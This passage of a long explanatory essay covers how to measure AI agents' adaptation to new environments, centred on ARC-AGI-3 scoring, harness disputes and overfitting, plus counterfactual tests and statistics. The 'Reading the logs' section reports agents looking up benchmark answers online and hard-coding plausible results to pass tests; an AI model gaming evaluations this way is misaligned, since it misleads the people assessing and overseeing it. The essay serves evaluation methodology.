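- 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test models through the AI companies' own online services. The companies' servers receive every picture of the game, so there is a small risk of a leak.
- 55 fully private games for a competition on the platform Kaggle, where entries run offline.

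ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four secret games for every public one. The designers also gave the secret games a wider range of rules, which overlap little with those of the public games and are combined in more complicated ways. Practice on the public games should therefore help less. But the secret games are also harder, so a lower score on them doesn't by itself show a failure to generalize. The private codebases in SWE-bench Pro had the same problem.

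### The program-length test

Each game also had to be new compared with existing video games and with the foundation's other games. The developers judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs joined together. For example, if each separate program has 100 lines, the two games are too similar when a single program of 100 lines or fewer solves both.

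The test is sensible in principle because a program that solves two games can contain their shared logic once, so the saving in length measures how much they have in common. But the 50% limit is very lenient. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it can't be shorter than the shortest program for either game. If the separate programs are as short as possible, the combined program can be half their total length only when all three are the same length. Suppose two games each need a 100-line program, and 60 of those lines are shared. The combined program would need about 140 lines, which is 30% shorter than 200, so the games would count as sufficiently distinct. Real programs are rarely as short as possible, so the test may catch a few more pairs, but it mainly excludes near-copies.

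The test also measures how much the games differ from one another, not how new they are to a model. A maze with guards and a sliding-block puzzle need different programs, but a model may know both kinds of puzzle well. The foundation relied on its designers to judge how new the games were compared with existing ones. A designer can easily misjudge what is new to a model, as Hume discovered with his transposition problem.

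### Task-specific and domain-specific overfitting

A system can also do well because someone prepared it for the benchmark. The foundation distinguishes two forms of this, one of which is task-specific overfitting, where a system is prepared for particular public games and then tested on them. To show how easy this is, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. For this reason, the foundation excludes public-set scores from its official leaderboard.

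Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training it on many similar games or by building helpful facts into the harness. The official prompt in April told the model little more than that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to submit a move. The harness in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) also tells the agent that later levels usually extend the rules of earlier ones, that the same moves always have the same results, and that it should use as few moves as possible. These facts apply to the secret games too, and they reduce the exploration an agent needs. For example, an agent told that the game is deterministic doesn't need to repeat a move to check whether the result varies.

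The foundation bases part of its case against special harnesses on the early test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 and 0% on bp35. A team at Duke University wrote the harness, which let the model run Python code to search its record of past moves.

The foundation calls this "clear evidence" that such harnesses don't transfer. But tr87 wasn't one of the three public games the team had built the harness around, so the 97.1% score on it is an example of transfer. The harness helped on some new games and not on others. The two results better support the foundation's other conclusion, that the model could read the grids well enough to play.

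Some of the early failures on ARC-AGI-3 may have come from trouble reading pictures rather than working out rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five public games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. The same model had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games in March. However, the two tests used different games and harnesses, and the text versions could not reproduce the spatial parts of the puzzles exactly.

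### How the score works

The benchmark uses Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), which compares the number of moves the agent made on each level with a human baseline. The baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed that level on their first attempt, or the higher of the two middle counts when the number of people is even. Thinking, running code and calling other tools don't count as moves.

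If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the agent's number of moves, then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. For a game with n levels of which the agent completes the first k, it is

game score = min[(1 + 2 + … + k), (1 × S₁ + 2 × S₂ + … + k × Sₖ)] ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

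where S₁ is the score for level 1. The first term in the square brackets prevents unusually efficient play on some levels from making up for levels the agent never finished. The benchmark score is the average over all games. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum. So do the formula in *Schema* (2026) and the description in *VISTA* (2026), two papers on harnesses for these games.

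Suppose a game has five levels with a human baseline of 10 moves each, and the agent completes them in 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 moves:

| Level | Agent's moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.0000 |
| 2 | 10 | 100% | 2 | 2.0000 |
| 3 | 20 | 25% | 3 | 0.7500 |
| 4 | 20 | 25% | 4 | 1.0000 |
| 5 | 40 | 6.25% | 5 | 0.3125 |

The last column adds up to 5.0625. Dividing by 15, the sum of the weights, gives a game score of 33.75%, even though the agent won the game and used only twice as many moves as a person. If its move counts for the levels had come in reverse order, so that it started slowly and finished at human speed, it would have scored 68.75%. An agent can therefore make a lot of progress and still score low, and the gap between scores of 8% and 60% exaggerates the difference in how many levels two agents can complete.

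To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent once it has made five times as many moves as a human on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level that takes that long earns at most 4%. But if the agent can't continue to the next level, it also can't score on the later levels, which have the most weight.

### Scores on the semi-private games

At launch in March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. Scores rose slowly at first, with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 setting a record of 1.5% (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, presumably in the same harness.

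Since September, the foundation has reported results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long histories, using features from the model's developer. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the official table in ARC Prize's *Results*, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), which reports the foundation's December results.

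| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The strongest models score near the maximum with the Provider Adapter. They have more room to improve in the Standard harness, where the ranking changes and Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points. Models evidently differ in how well they perform with only their own notes.

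The official table is easy to misread because it puts GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% in one column without naming the harness. Many reports compared the two scores directly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that they come from different tests and admits that TNW's earlier coverage missed this. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

### Retained reasoning and compaction

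The dispute over harnesses began in the spring, after the foundation examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the foundation attributed the models' scores of under 1% to three recurring kinds of mistake. This analysis led OpenAI to look at GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, and OpenAI traced much of the model's confusion to the harness.

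The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had a record of its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. It had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 pictures, fewer than a long game produces.

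OpenAI's remedies were retained reasoning, which keeps the model's earlier private thoughts in its context, and compaction, which replaces an overly long history with a summary. They nearly tripled the score on the public games and cut the amount of text the model wrote to about a sixth.

OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings people use in practice. The argument is reasonable, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in it. OpenAI's models retain their earlier reasoning both in training and when deployed in ChatGPT and Codex. For such a model, a harness that erases its reasoning after every move is an unfamiliar environment, so a low score partly reflects trouble with the harness rather than the game.

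The foundation replied that its scores use a standard setup without company-specific features so that comparisons are fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a further disagreement over whether the setup was equal, because the foundation may have connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. The foundation has also changed the standard setup, rewording its prompt around the time of the Opus 4.8 test to explicitly invite the model to write notes.

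ARC Prize now uses the two harnesses to measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the foundation thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under them. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features designed for it. These features are used in every long conversation and contain no facts about ARC-AGI-3, so using them isn't domain-specific overfitting. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant for judging how an agent would cope with new software at work, because a company would leave those features on.

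GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings show how much memory matters. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including with reasoning off. In the Standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 17.5% at the low setting and 35.2% with reasoning off. TNW emphasizes that the model did better in the Provider Adapter without reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

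Oddly, the model scored twice as high with reasoning off as it did at the low setting. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps, while at the low setting it thinks briefly in private and then loses those thoughts. Each figure probably comes from one run over the 55 games, so some of the difference may also be due to chance.

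The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, less than the $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7%. The human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Astra's written world models

In the Standard harness, Astra's notes are its memory, and they show how it understood the games. Astra wrote down object positions, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans, in a shorthand it made up as it played. In the game s5i5, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record the order in which it would change two coloured mechanisms. It also listed which cell to click for each operation, such as (49,18) for "rotate". In another game, it recorded the turn number, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but considered Astra's more precise and compact.

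The foundation also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In the game tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way. It then added programs for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened.

Both the notes and the programs are world models that the agent built during the game. They are stronger evidence of learning than the score alone, because they contain rules that the agent could check against the game. But the examples presumably come from public games, since the foundation keeps the others secret. Astra did best with the Provider Adapter, where part of its understanding may be in private reasoning that the foundation can't read, which matters for oversight.

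With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected agents to need many more moves than people even once they could win. It now observes that strong models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

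### Scores on the public games

In the summer of 2026, several teams announced scores close to 100% before any model had come near that on the secret games. All of these results come from the 25 public games:

| Harness | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 42.83% |
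| Schema | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.35% |
| Schema | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 98.98% |
| VISTA | Claude Opus 5 | 100% |
| AVO | Claude Opus 5 | 100% |

Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against past moves and use it to plan. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report running every game once, then using a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting to repeat the games that scored below 80, and keeping the better result for each. Keeping the better of two attempts raises the average even if the second setup is no better than the first. It also requires knowing the scores, which an agent in a new environment wouldn't have.

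NVIDIA (2026) announced that its general agent system, AVO, had raised Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%. The 30% matches the model's official score on the semi-private games, but the 100% comes from the public ones. Part of the increase therefore comes from switching to easier games.

Harness builders could also study the public games for months. These scores show that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol can play such games very well with the right support. OpenAI's smaller increase shows that general memory features provide some of that support, but the scores don't show how much of the rest would help in games the builders had never seen.

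### When a model builds its own harness

Lehmann and Vahdati studied this question by having models build the harness. For each of nine combinations of model and reasoning setting, the model built three harnesses independently, giving 27 in total. Each time, the model started with a nearly empty folder, wrote a complete harness and played five public games with it. It then read the logs and scores and revised the harness, and repeated this once. The other 20 public games were held out and provided no feedback for the revisions.

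The average scores on the two groups of games were similar at first, at 26.13 and 24.54. After two revisions, the average had risen by 8.42 points on the five games but by only 2.80 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain was −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average gain could be zero or moderately large. Fifteen harnesses improved on the held-out games and twelve got worse.

The difference between the two gains is clearer, at 5.62 points with an interval from 1.78 to 9.77, so much of the improvement on the five games was specific to them. This is task-specific overfitting with no human involved, and it supports the foundation's decision to ignore public scores. A developer who reports progress only on the games used to improve the harness will probably overstate how much the harness helps elsewhere.

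Individual results varied widely. One revision changed how a GPT-5.6 Sol harness managed its moves and memory, and the held-out score rose from 29.24 to 53.56. In another Sol harness, two revisions halved the held-out score from 43.95 to 21.99 but made play much cheaper. Scores also vary somewhat without any revision. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished harness ten times, the standard deviation was about four points.

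The models changed every harness, although they could have left it as it was. Keeping whichever version scored best on the five games would have raised the held-out gain to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. But Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

The study is about improving a harness and doesn't test whether an agent can learn a new game. The harnesses that GPT-6 Astra built for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6, which left little room for improvement. All 25 games were also public, so some models' training data may have included them.

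### Did the models learn to adapt?

Better memory clearly accounts for part of the rise on the semi-private games, but memory is part of real adaptation, since neither a person nor an agent can learn a game while forgetting what a key does. The low scores in the spring therefore understated what the models could learn. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* had raised the possibility that those scores were an artifact that would disappear once models had better memory.

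That was only partly right, because the models themselves also improved a great deal. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private games with the same kind of support. In the Standard harness, where neither model had that support, Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A leak from the semi-private set is possible but unlikely to explain Astra's first results. OpenAI's servers had received pictures of these games when the foundation tested earlier models. However, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored below 8%, so they probably reached few of the later levels and produced few solutions that anyone could have trained on. A model that had memorized winning moves would only need to recognize each game and repeat them, so it should do well in the Standard harness too, but Astra lost more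 than a third of the available score there.

The risk grows with each successful test. By the time GPT-6.2 was tested, solutions to nearly all the semi-private games had passed through OpenAI's servers. There is no sign that the company trained on them, but the 100% score in November adds less evidence of generalization than the 99.9% score in September did. The foundation can't check whether it did by testing the same models on the fully private games, because it would have to send those games through the same servers.

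Training on lookalike games is harder to rule out. The foundation's software for building such games is public, so a developer could use it to make many of them for training. The foundation tries to discount specially prepared systems on its leaderboard, but it can't inspect a company's training data. Its report on Astra doesn't address whether OpenAI trained on similar games.

The foundation made the secret games different from the public ones to guard against this kind of practice, but the Kaggle competition suggests that preparation still helps a lot. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The competition uses the fully private games, and entries run offline, so the games could not leak to an AI company. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes Kaggle entries as purpose-built systems with strict limits on computing power. ARC Prize (2026) had given Tufa Labs an earlier prize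 in the same competition for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code. To build a system that does well, designers therefore need to know the format, and perhaps the usual kinds of rule, but they don't need to have seen the games.

Even if OpenAI trained Astra on lookalike games, Astra must still have worked out much of each secret game while playing. If the program-length test and the designers' judgement were roughly sound, no training game would have had the same set of rules. Practice could have taught Astra to try each key, watch what moves and write down the rules. Similar working habits transferred from office tasks to software engineering. These habits would help in any unfamiliar environment, but Astra may have learned them in a form that works only on coloured grids with levels.

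Astra may have needed few moves because it draws better conclusions from each observation than people do, or because it started with good guesses about how such games work. The average comparison with people can't distinguish these explanations, but the foundation has also estimated the fewest moves needed by a player who already knows the rules. If an agent came close to that number on levels that introduce a rule it could only discover by trial, prior knowledge would be the more likely explanation.

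The results are good evidence that, by late 2026, the strongest agents could find the rules and goals of new puzzle games by experiment, and do so in fewer moves than most people who finish them. They are weaker evidence about environments in general. ARC Prize notes that the games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents the benchmark as "saturated". ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalization, but says it isn't claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

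## How to build a new environment and check the result

The ARC-AGI-3 results are unusually good evidence of generalization because the agents had no documentation and the foundation kept the games secret. In most of the other cases, the agents had more to go on:

| Case | What was new | Documentation the agent had | Nearest familiar relative | Human baseline | Who could have seen the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
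| SIMA 2 in ASKA | Menus and visuals | Task instructions, and perhaps public guides in pretraining | Valheim | People new to the game | Anyone could play the game, but the SIMA Team wrote the tasks |
| Slay the Spire 2 | Two characters, many cards and monsters | Descriptions of effects during play | The first game | The developer's win rate for players | Anyone since March 2026 |
| Anthropic's fictional chip | The chip and its instruction set | The simulator's code | Google's TPU | More than 1,000 applicants | Applicants since 2024, everyone since January 2026 |
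| PLENA in KernelCraft | Instructions for blocks of a matrix | A long manual with programming advice | RISC-V, for some instructions | None, only a compiler | The research team, though a paper had described the chip |
| MTIA in KernelEvolve | The chip's special commands | A library with example programs | Triton on graphics processors | None, only PyTorch's code | Anyone could know the operations, but few people the chip's code |
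| Private code in SWE-bench Pro | The startups' code | The code and a detailed task description | Public projects with similar frameworks | None | Scale AI and the startups |
| Brainfuck and other rare languages | Languages with little public code | Commands, patterns and common mistakes | Python | One of the researchers | Anyone |
| The altered calendar | One detail of how it works | Complete or partial | Ordinary calendar software | None | The research team |
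| ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games | Rules and goals | None | Other puzzle games, 25 of them public | Members of the public | The foundation, its testers and the AI companies it tested |

The nine rows differ in several columns at once, so comparing their scores is a poor way to measure the effect of novelty. Four of them also lack a human baseline, which makes it hard to tell whether the tasks were difficult in themselves. A tester can avoid both problems by building several versions of one environment, changing one thing in each, and testing people on them as well.

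### Changing the rules of a familiar task

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 kinds of task that language models often did well and made "counterfactual" versions by changing one of the usual assumptions in each. One was addition in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and 27 + 62 is 100. A model that has learned the procedure for addition only has to carry at nine instead of ten, while one that has memorized base-10 sums will answer 89. Another task used a version of Python that numbers the items of a list from 1 instead of 0.

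GPT-4 and three other models usually did better than chance on the changed tasks, but consistently worse than on the originals. To check whether the models had missed the new rule, the team also asked much easier questions about it, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did worse on the full changed tasks than on the originals.

All four models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so text about them is much more common. At least for addition, a base's frequency in the training data seems to have mattered more than its closeness to base 10.

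Those models are long obsolete, but Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 11 newer ones in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. Each model received a program in a small C-like language, along with the language's formal rules, and had to predict the final values of the variables. In one altered version of the language, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so that + meant subtraction. In the other, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the symbols but kept their meanings. The table shows the percentage of programs each model got right.

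| Model | Programs | Ordinary | Renamed symbols | Exchanged meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Short, written by people | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| GPT-5-mini | Short, written by people | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| o3-mini | Short, written by people | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| QwQ 32B | Short, written by people | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Long, generated automatically | 69 | 47 | 39 |
| GPT-5-mini | Long, generated automatically | 55 | 23 | 17 |

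Neither change had much effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the short programs, but its score on the long ones fell 30 points when the meanings changed. Developers have since released much stronger models, which would presumably do better, but an easy version of such a test could still miss a weakness that appears in longer work.

The study also shows that a single score is easy to misread. GPT-5-mini got every short program right even without the rules, so its 100% score with them isn't evidence that it used them. The format of the rules also affected the scores. The scores above come from rules that break each calculation into very small steps. With rules that use larger steps, QwQ 32B scored 71% on exchanged meanings instead of 7%.

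Models also split the rare letters into several tokens, so renaming roughly doubled the typical length of the long programs, from 9,183 tokens to 19,016. Some of the drop may come from this extra length. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, avoided this problem by choosing new symbols that each take one token. They also set an easier task, asking models whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. The open models they tested still did especially poorly when the symbols changed, so length probably isn't the whole explanation.

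These models had to work everything out without running code. An agent with a simulator could run a single line and discover that `+` subtracts, so it might do much better, as agents with an interpreter did in Brainfuck.

### A fictional chip in four versions

To test an agent this way, a tester can invent a chip with perhaps 20 instructions and write a simulator for it, a manual and a set of tasks such as sorting a list. Apart from the deliberate change, the agent would get the same documents and tools in every version. Here is how two of the instructions might look:

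| Version | Instruction that adds | Instruction that subtracts | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary names | ADD | SUB | Yes |
| 2. Renamed instructions | KOV | DEX | Yes |
| 3. Familiar names, changed effects | SUB | ADD | Yes |
| 4. No manual | KOV | DEX | No |

All four versions describe the same machine. Replacing the names in a correct program for one version makes it correct for another, so the best solution is equally long in each. If the tester draws the new names and the exchanges at random after the model's release, the model can't have trained on that exact combination.

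Version 1 is the baseline. If the agent does badly on it, the tasks may be too hard or the agent may be unable to program this kind of chip, and there is little point in running the other versions. If the agent does well, it may have guessed most of the instructions from their names.

A lower score in version 2 suggests that familiar names were helping the agent. The agent may still be able to learn new instructions, because the new names, as with the disguised repositories, may just be less informative or have unwanted associations. It would be sensible to try several sets of neutral names, each with the same number of tokens as the originals. If the score doesn't fall, the agent can connect new names to operations it already knows, which is useful but doesn't require learning a new operation.

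In version 3, a lower score suggests that habit is interfering with the agent's use of the manual. The tester can check this by asking the agent what SUB does on this chip. An agent that answers correctly and then uses SUB to subtract has understood the manual but failed to apply it. A low score here would be a poor guide to performance on most new hardware, because real designers try to avoid misleading names. But a high score is more informative than one in the first two versions. Knowledge of ordinary chips leads to wrong programs in version 3, so the agent must have learned the changed effects from the manual or the simulator.

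Version 4 keeps the new names because ordinary ones would let the agent guess too much without a manual. The agent gets only a list of the instructions and the number of inputs each one takes. Version 2 is the right comparison, since it differs only in having the manual. The drop in score from version 2 to version 4 measures how much the manual helped under that limit on attempts. A larger limit might shrink the drop by allowing more experiments. A version 4 score well above zero would be good evidence that the agent can work out what instructions do by experiment, provided it can't read the simulator's source code or find the answers in error messages.

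Exchanging two effects gives the agent nothing fundamentally new to learn. To test how an agent handles unfamiliar mechanisms, a tester has to add one, such as memory that erases a value when the program reads it. That would also change which programs are best and might change the difficulty, so a human baseline becomes much more important.

The tasks must also require the agent to use what is new in the environment. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real Arm processors, which have gained several groups of instructions over the years. One experiment kept the machine (Apple's M4) and 20 kernels fixed and let GPT-5.6 Luna use progressively newer instructions. With only Neon, the oldest group, its code averaged 14.1% of the speed of expert code. When it could also use SME2, the newest group, the average fell to 8.5%, even though the agent could still have written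 the same Neon code. None of its final kernels used SME2's matrix instructions, the main new feature.

Giving the agent Arm's documentation raised its SME2 score from 8.3% to 13.0%, but the agent improved by avoiding the new instructions. Huang and colleagues inspected the code and found that 14 of the 20 best programs now used the older Neon instructions, up from seven, while none used the newer vector mode, down from six. On the fictional chip, a tester could prevent this by leaving out the older instructions or by setting tasks that only the new ones can solve.

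### Adjusting for difficulty

Changed effects may make a task harder for everyone. One way to allow for this is to have human experts attempt both versions and subtract their loss from the agent's. These figures are invented:

| | Ordinary names | Changed effects | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Human experts | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

The calculation is

(60 − 30) − (50 − 48) = 28

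The agent's score therefore fell 28 points more than the human score. To attribute this difference to the agent's trouble with changed effects, the tester has to assume that without this trouble the agent would have lost two points, as humans did.

That assumption is reasonable here because both groups start near the middle of the scale, but it can fail near the top. Suppose the experts had instead fallen from 95% to 85%. By subtraction, the agent would still have fallen 20 points more than the experts. But the experts' odds (successes divided by failures) would have fallen from 19 to about 5.7, a factor of 3.4, while the agent's fell from 1.5 to about 0.43, a factor of 3.5. Measured by odds, the agent would have lost hardly more than the experts. If the two calculations disagree this much, the tester should report both, or choose tasks on which people and agents start with similar scores.

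Another assumption is that the two groups work under comparable conditions, with the same manual, simulator and scoring. Each person should attempt only one version, because solving a task once makes it easier the second time. Random assignment then keeps the better programmers from ending up in one group. The agent needs to start each version with no memory of the others.

The time limit is harder to match. Wu and colleagues thought people might do worse on counterfactual tasks under a fixed time limit, but not with ample time to reason and revise, though they didn't test this. A short limit could therefore make people's scores drop more in the new environment and make the gap between the agent's drop and theirs look smaller.

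Human experts have habits too. If some of them keep typing ADD when they mean to add, their score is lower partly because of the same interference the tester is looking for in the agent, and the subtraction removes that shared part. The 28 points therefore estimate how much more habit lowers the agent's score than these experts' score, rather than the total effect of habit on the agent.

Testers sometimes use existing expert code as the baseline instead of having people attempt the tasks, but the quality of that code can vary a lot. Across 79 kernels in KernelShift, agents tended to do worse against the expert version the more the experts had sped it up. Agents beat one type of reference kernel by a factor of six, but that reference was only 1.3 times as fast as plain code. If experts have had less time to optimize code for a new chip, an agent can appear to do better on that chip without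 having learned anything about it.

### How much could be chance

If an agent succeeds in 55 of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could easily be several points higher or lower. The standard error of a success rate p over n attempts is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For 55 successes in 100 attempts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 45% to 65%.

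The attempts often aren't independent. GPT-5.2's 56 successes in 100 runs on PLENA came from 20 tasks with five configurations each, and an agent that can write a kernel for one amount of data can often write it for another. In the extreme case, where all five configurations of a task succeed or fail together, 100 attempts give only as much information as 20, and the interval for 55% widens to about 33% to 77%.

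More generally, if each task has m configurations and r is the correlation between their results, the effective number of attempts is about

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If each task has five configurations and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, 100 attempts give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the confidence interval for the success rate is 38% to 72%. Adding new tasks is therefore usually better than adding configurations of existing ones.

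The difficulty adjustment is more uncertain because it combines four scores. If the agent and the experts each made 100 independent attempts at each version, the 95% interval for the 28-point excess would run from about 9 to 47. With only 25 human attempts per version, it would run from about −3 to 59, so the tester couldn't rule out that the agent lost no more than the experts. Human attempts are expensive, and having too few will be the main weakness of many studies. Using the same tasks in both versions and comparing the results task by task can narrow the interval.

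Repeating a run helps reveal variation that the formula misses. Over three runs of six SME2 kernels, GLM-5.3 averaged 21% of expert speed with a standard deviation of 19 points, so a single run could have made it look much weaker or stronger than its average. Scores can also vary with the computers used. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. More attempts on the same setup wouldn't reveal this error, so every version should run on identical machines.

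### Learning curves

A final score combines what an agent knew at the start with what it learned. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes exploration (finding out how a game works) from execution (carrying out a plan), but its score counts the actions for both together. To see how much an agent learns on the fictional chip, the tester can record its score after every ten simulator runs. An agent that starts near its final score probably needed to learn little, while one that climbs from near zero may have learned a lot.

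The curves for different versions are also worth comparing. If version 3 starts below version 1 but later catches up, the agent can drop its old habits once it sees them fail. If the gap stays the same, more attempts probably won't help.

A curve can rise without any learning because testers usually plot the best result so far, which never falls. An agent that tries enough random programs will occasionally find a better one. A simple control is to give another copy of the agent the same number of attempts but erase its memory between them. If the two curves look alike, the first agent gained little from its experience.

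The limit on tool calls can also affect the conclusion. Agents in KernelShift made most of their progress within 40 calls, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score was 23% to 25% higher after 100 calls than after 40. Most of that gain came from a few kernels that the agent restructured between calls 40 and 60.

### Reading the logs

Logs can show whether the agent got its score in the way the tester intended. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) collected 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks and used a language model to search some of the logs for specified behaviours. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online in eight cases. On two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests.

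The search also found a mistake in a harness. The official agent for TAU-bench, a test of airline customer service, had worked examples in its prompt, and some of these were actual test tasks. The problem was not apparent from the scores alone, and Kapoor and colleagues discovered it only after paying for the runs. They had to discard the results.

Logs are just as useful for explaining failures. In three of the benchmarks, agents ran into obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of the tasks they failed. These obstacles may not have caused every failure, but a tester who ignored them could easily blame poor generalization instead.

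Kapoor and colleagues manually checked a sample of the logs that the language model had flagged. This check measures how often a flag is correct, but not how many problems the model failed to flag. Estimating that number also requires reading a random sample of the unflagged logs.

On the fictional chip, the tester would look for attempts to read the simulator's source code, alter the tests or search the web. They would also note whether the agent looked up each instruction before using it, and whether it ran small experiments to test its guesses. An agent that wrote a correct program in version 3 on its first attempt without opening the manual would deserve particular suspicion.

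### Testing understanding separately from success

An agent may complete a task while knowing little about its environment, or understand the environment and fail for another reason. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Task2Quiz to measure task success and knowledge of the environment separately. Agents carried out 224 tasks, such as fetching an object from another room, in 30 text games. They then answered 1,967 questions on topics such as where things were, how the rooms connected and which key opened which lock. The software that generated each game also supplied the correct answers, so no person or model had to judge the agents' responses.

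The software checks whether the agent could have learned each answer. An agent that never entered the kitchen can't know there is an apple in it, so the software marks the question as unanswerable for that agent. This is fairer than counting a wrong answer as an ordinary mistake.

The two scores differed considerably for agents that kept their full history:

| Model | Tasks completed | Questions answered correctly |
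|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

Qwen3-32B completed the fewest tasks but had the highest quiz score. Liu and colleagues conclude that success is a poor proxy for understanding. The result certainly shows that the scores measure different things, but it may exaggerate how well Qwen understood the games. The quiz score counts all the questions, and "unanswerable" appears to be the correct response when the agent couldn't have known the answer. An agent that explored less would face more of these questions, and could score well by recognizing that it didn't know. Testers could avoid this problem by reporting scores for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, along with how much of the environment the agent explored.

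GPT-5.1 answered 62.5% of the location questions correctly, but only 35.9% of those about properties such as whether a box was locked, which an agent has to learn by trying to open it. Liu and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to agents exploring too little, since they usually try to finish the task in as few steps as possible.

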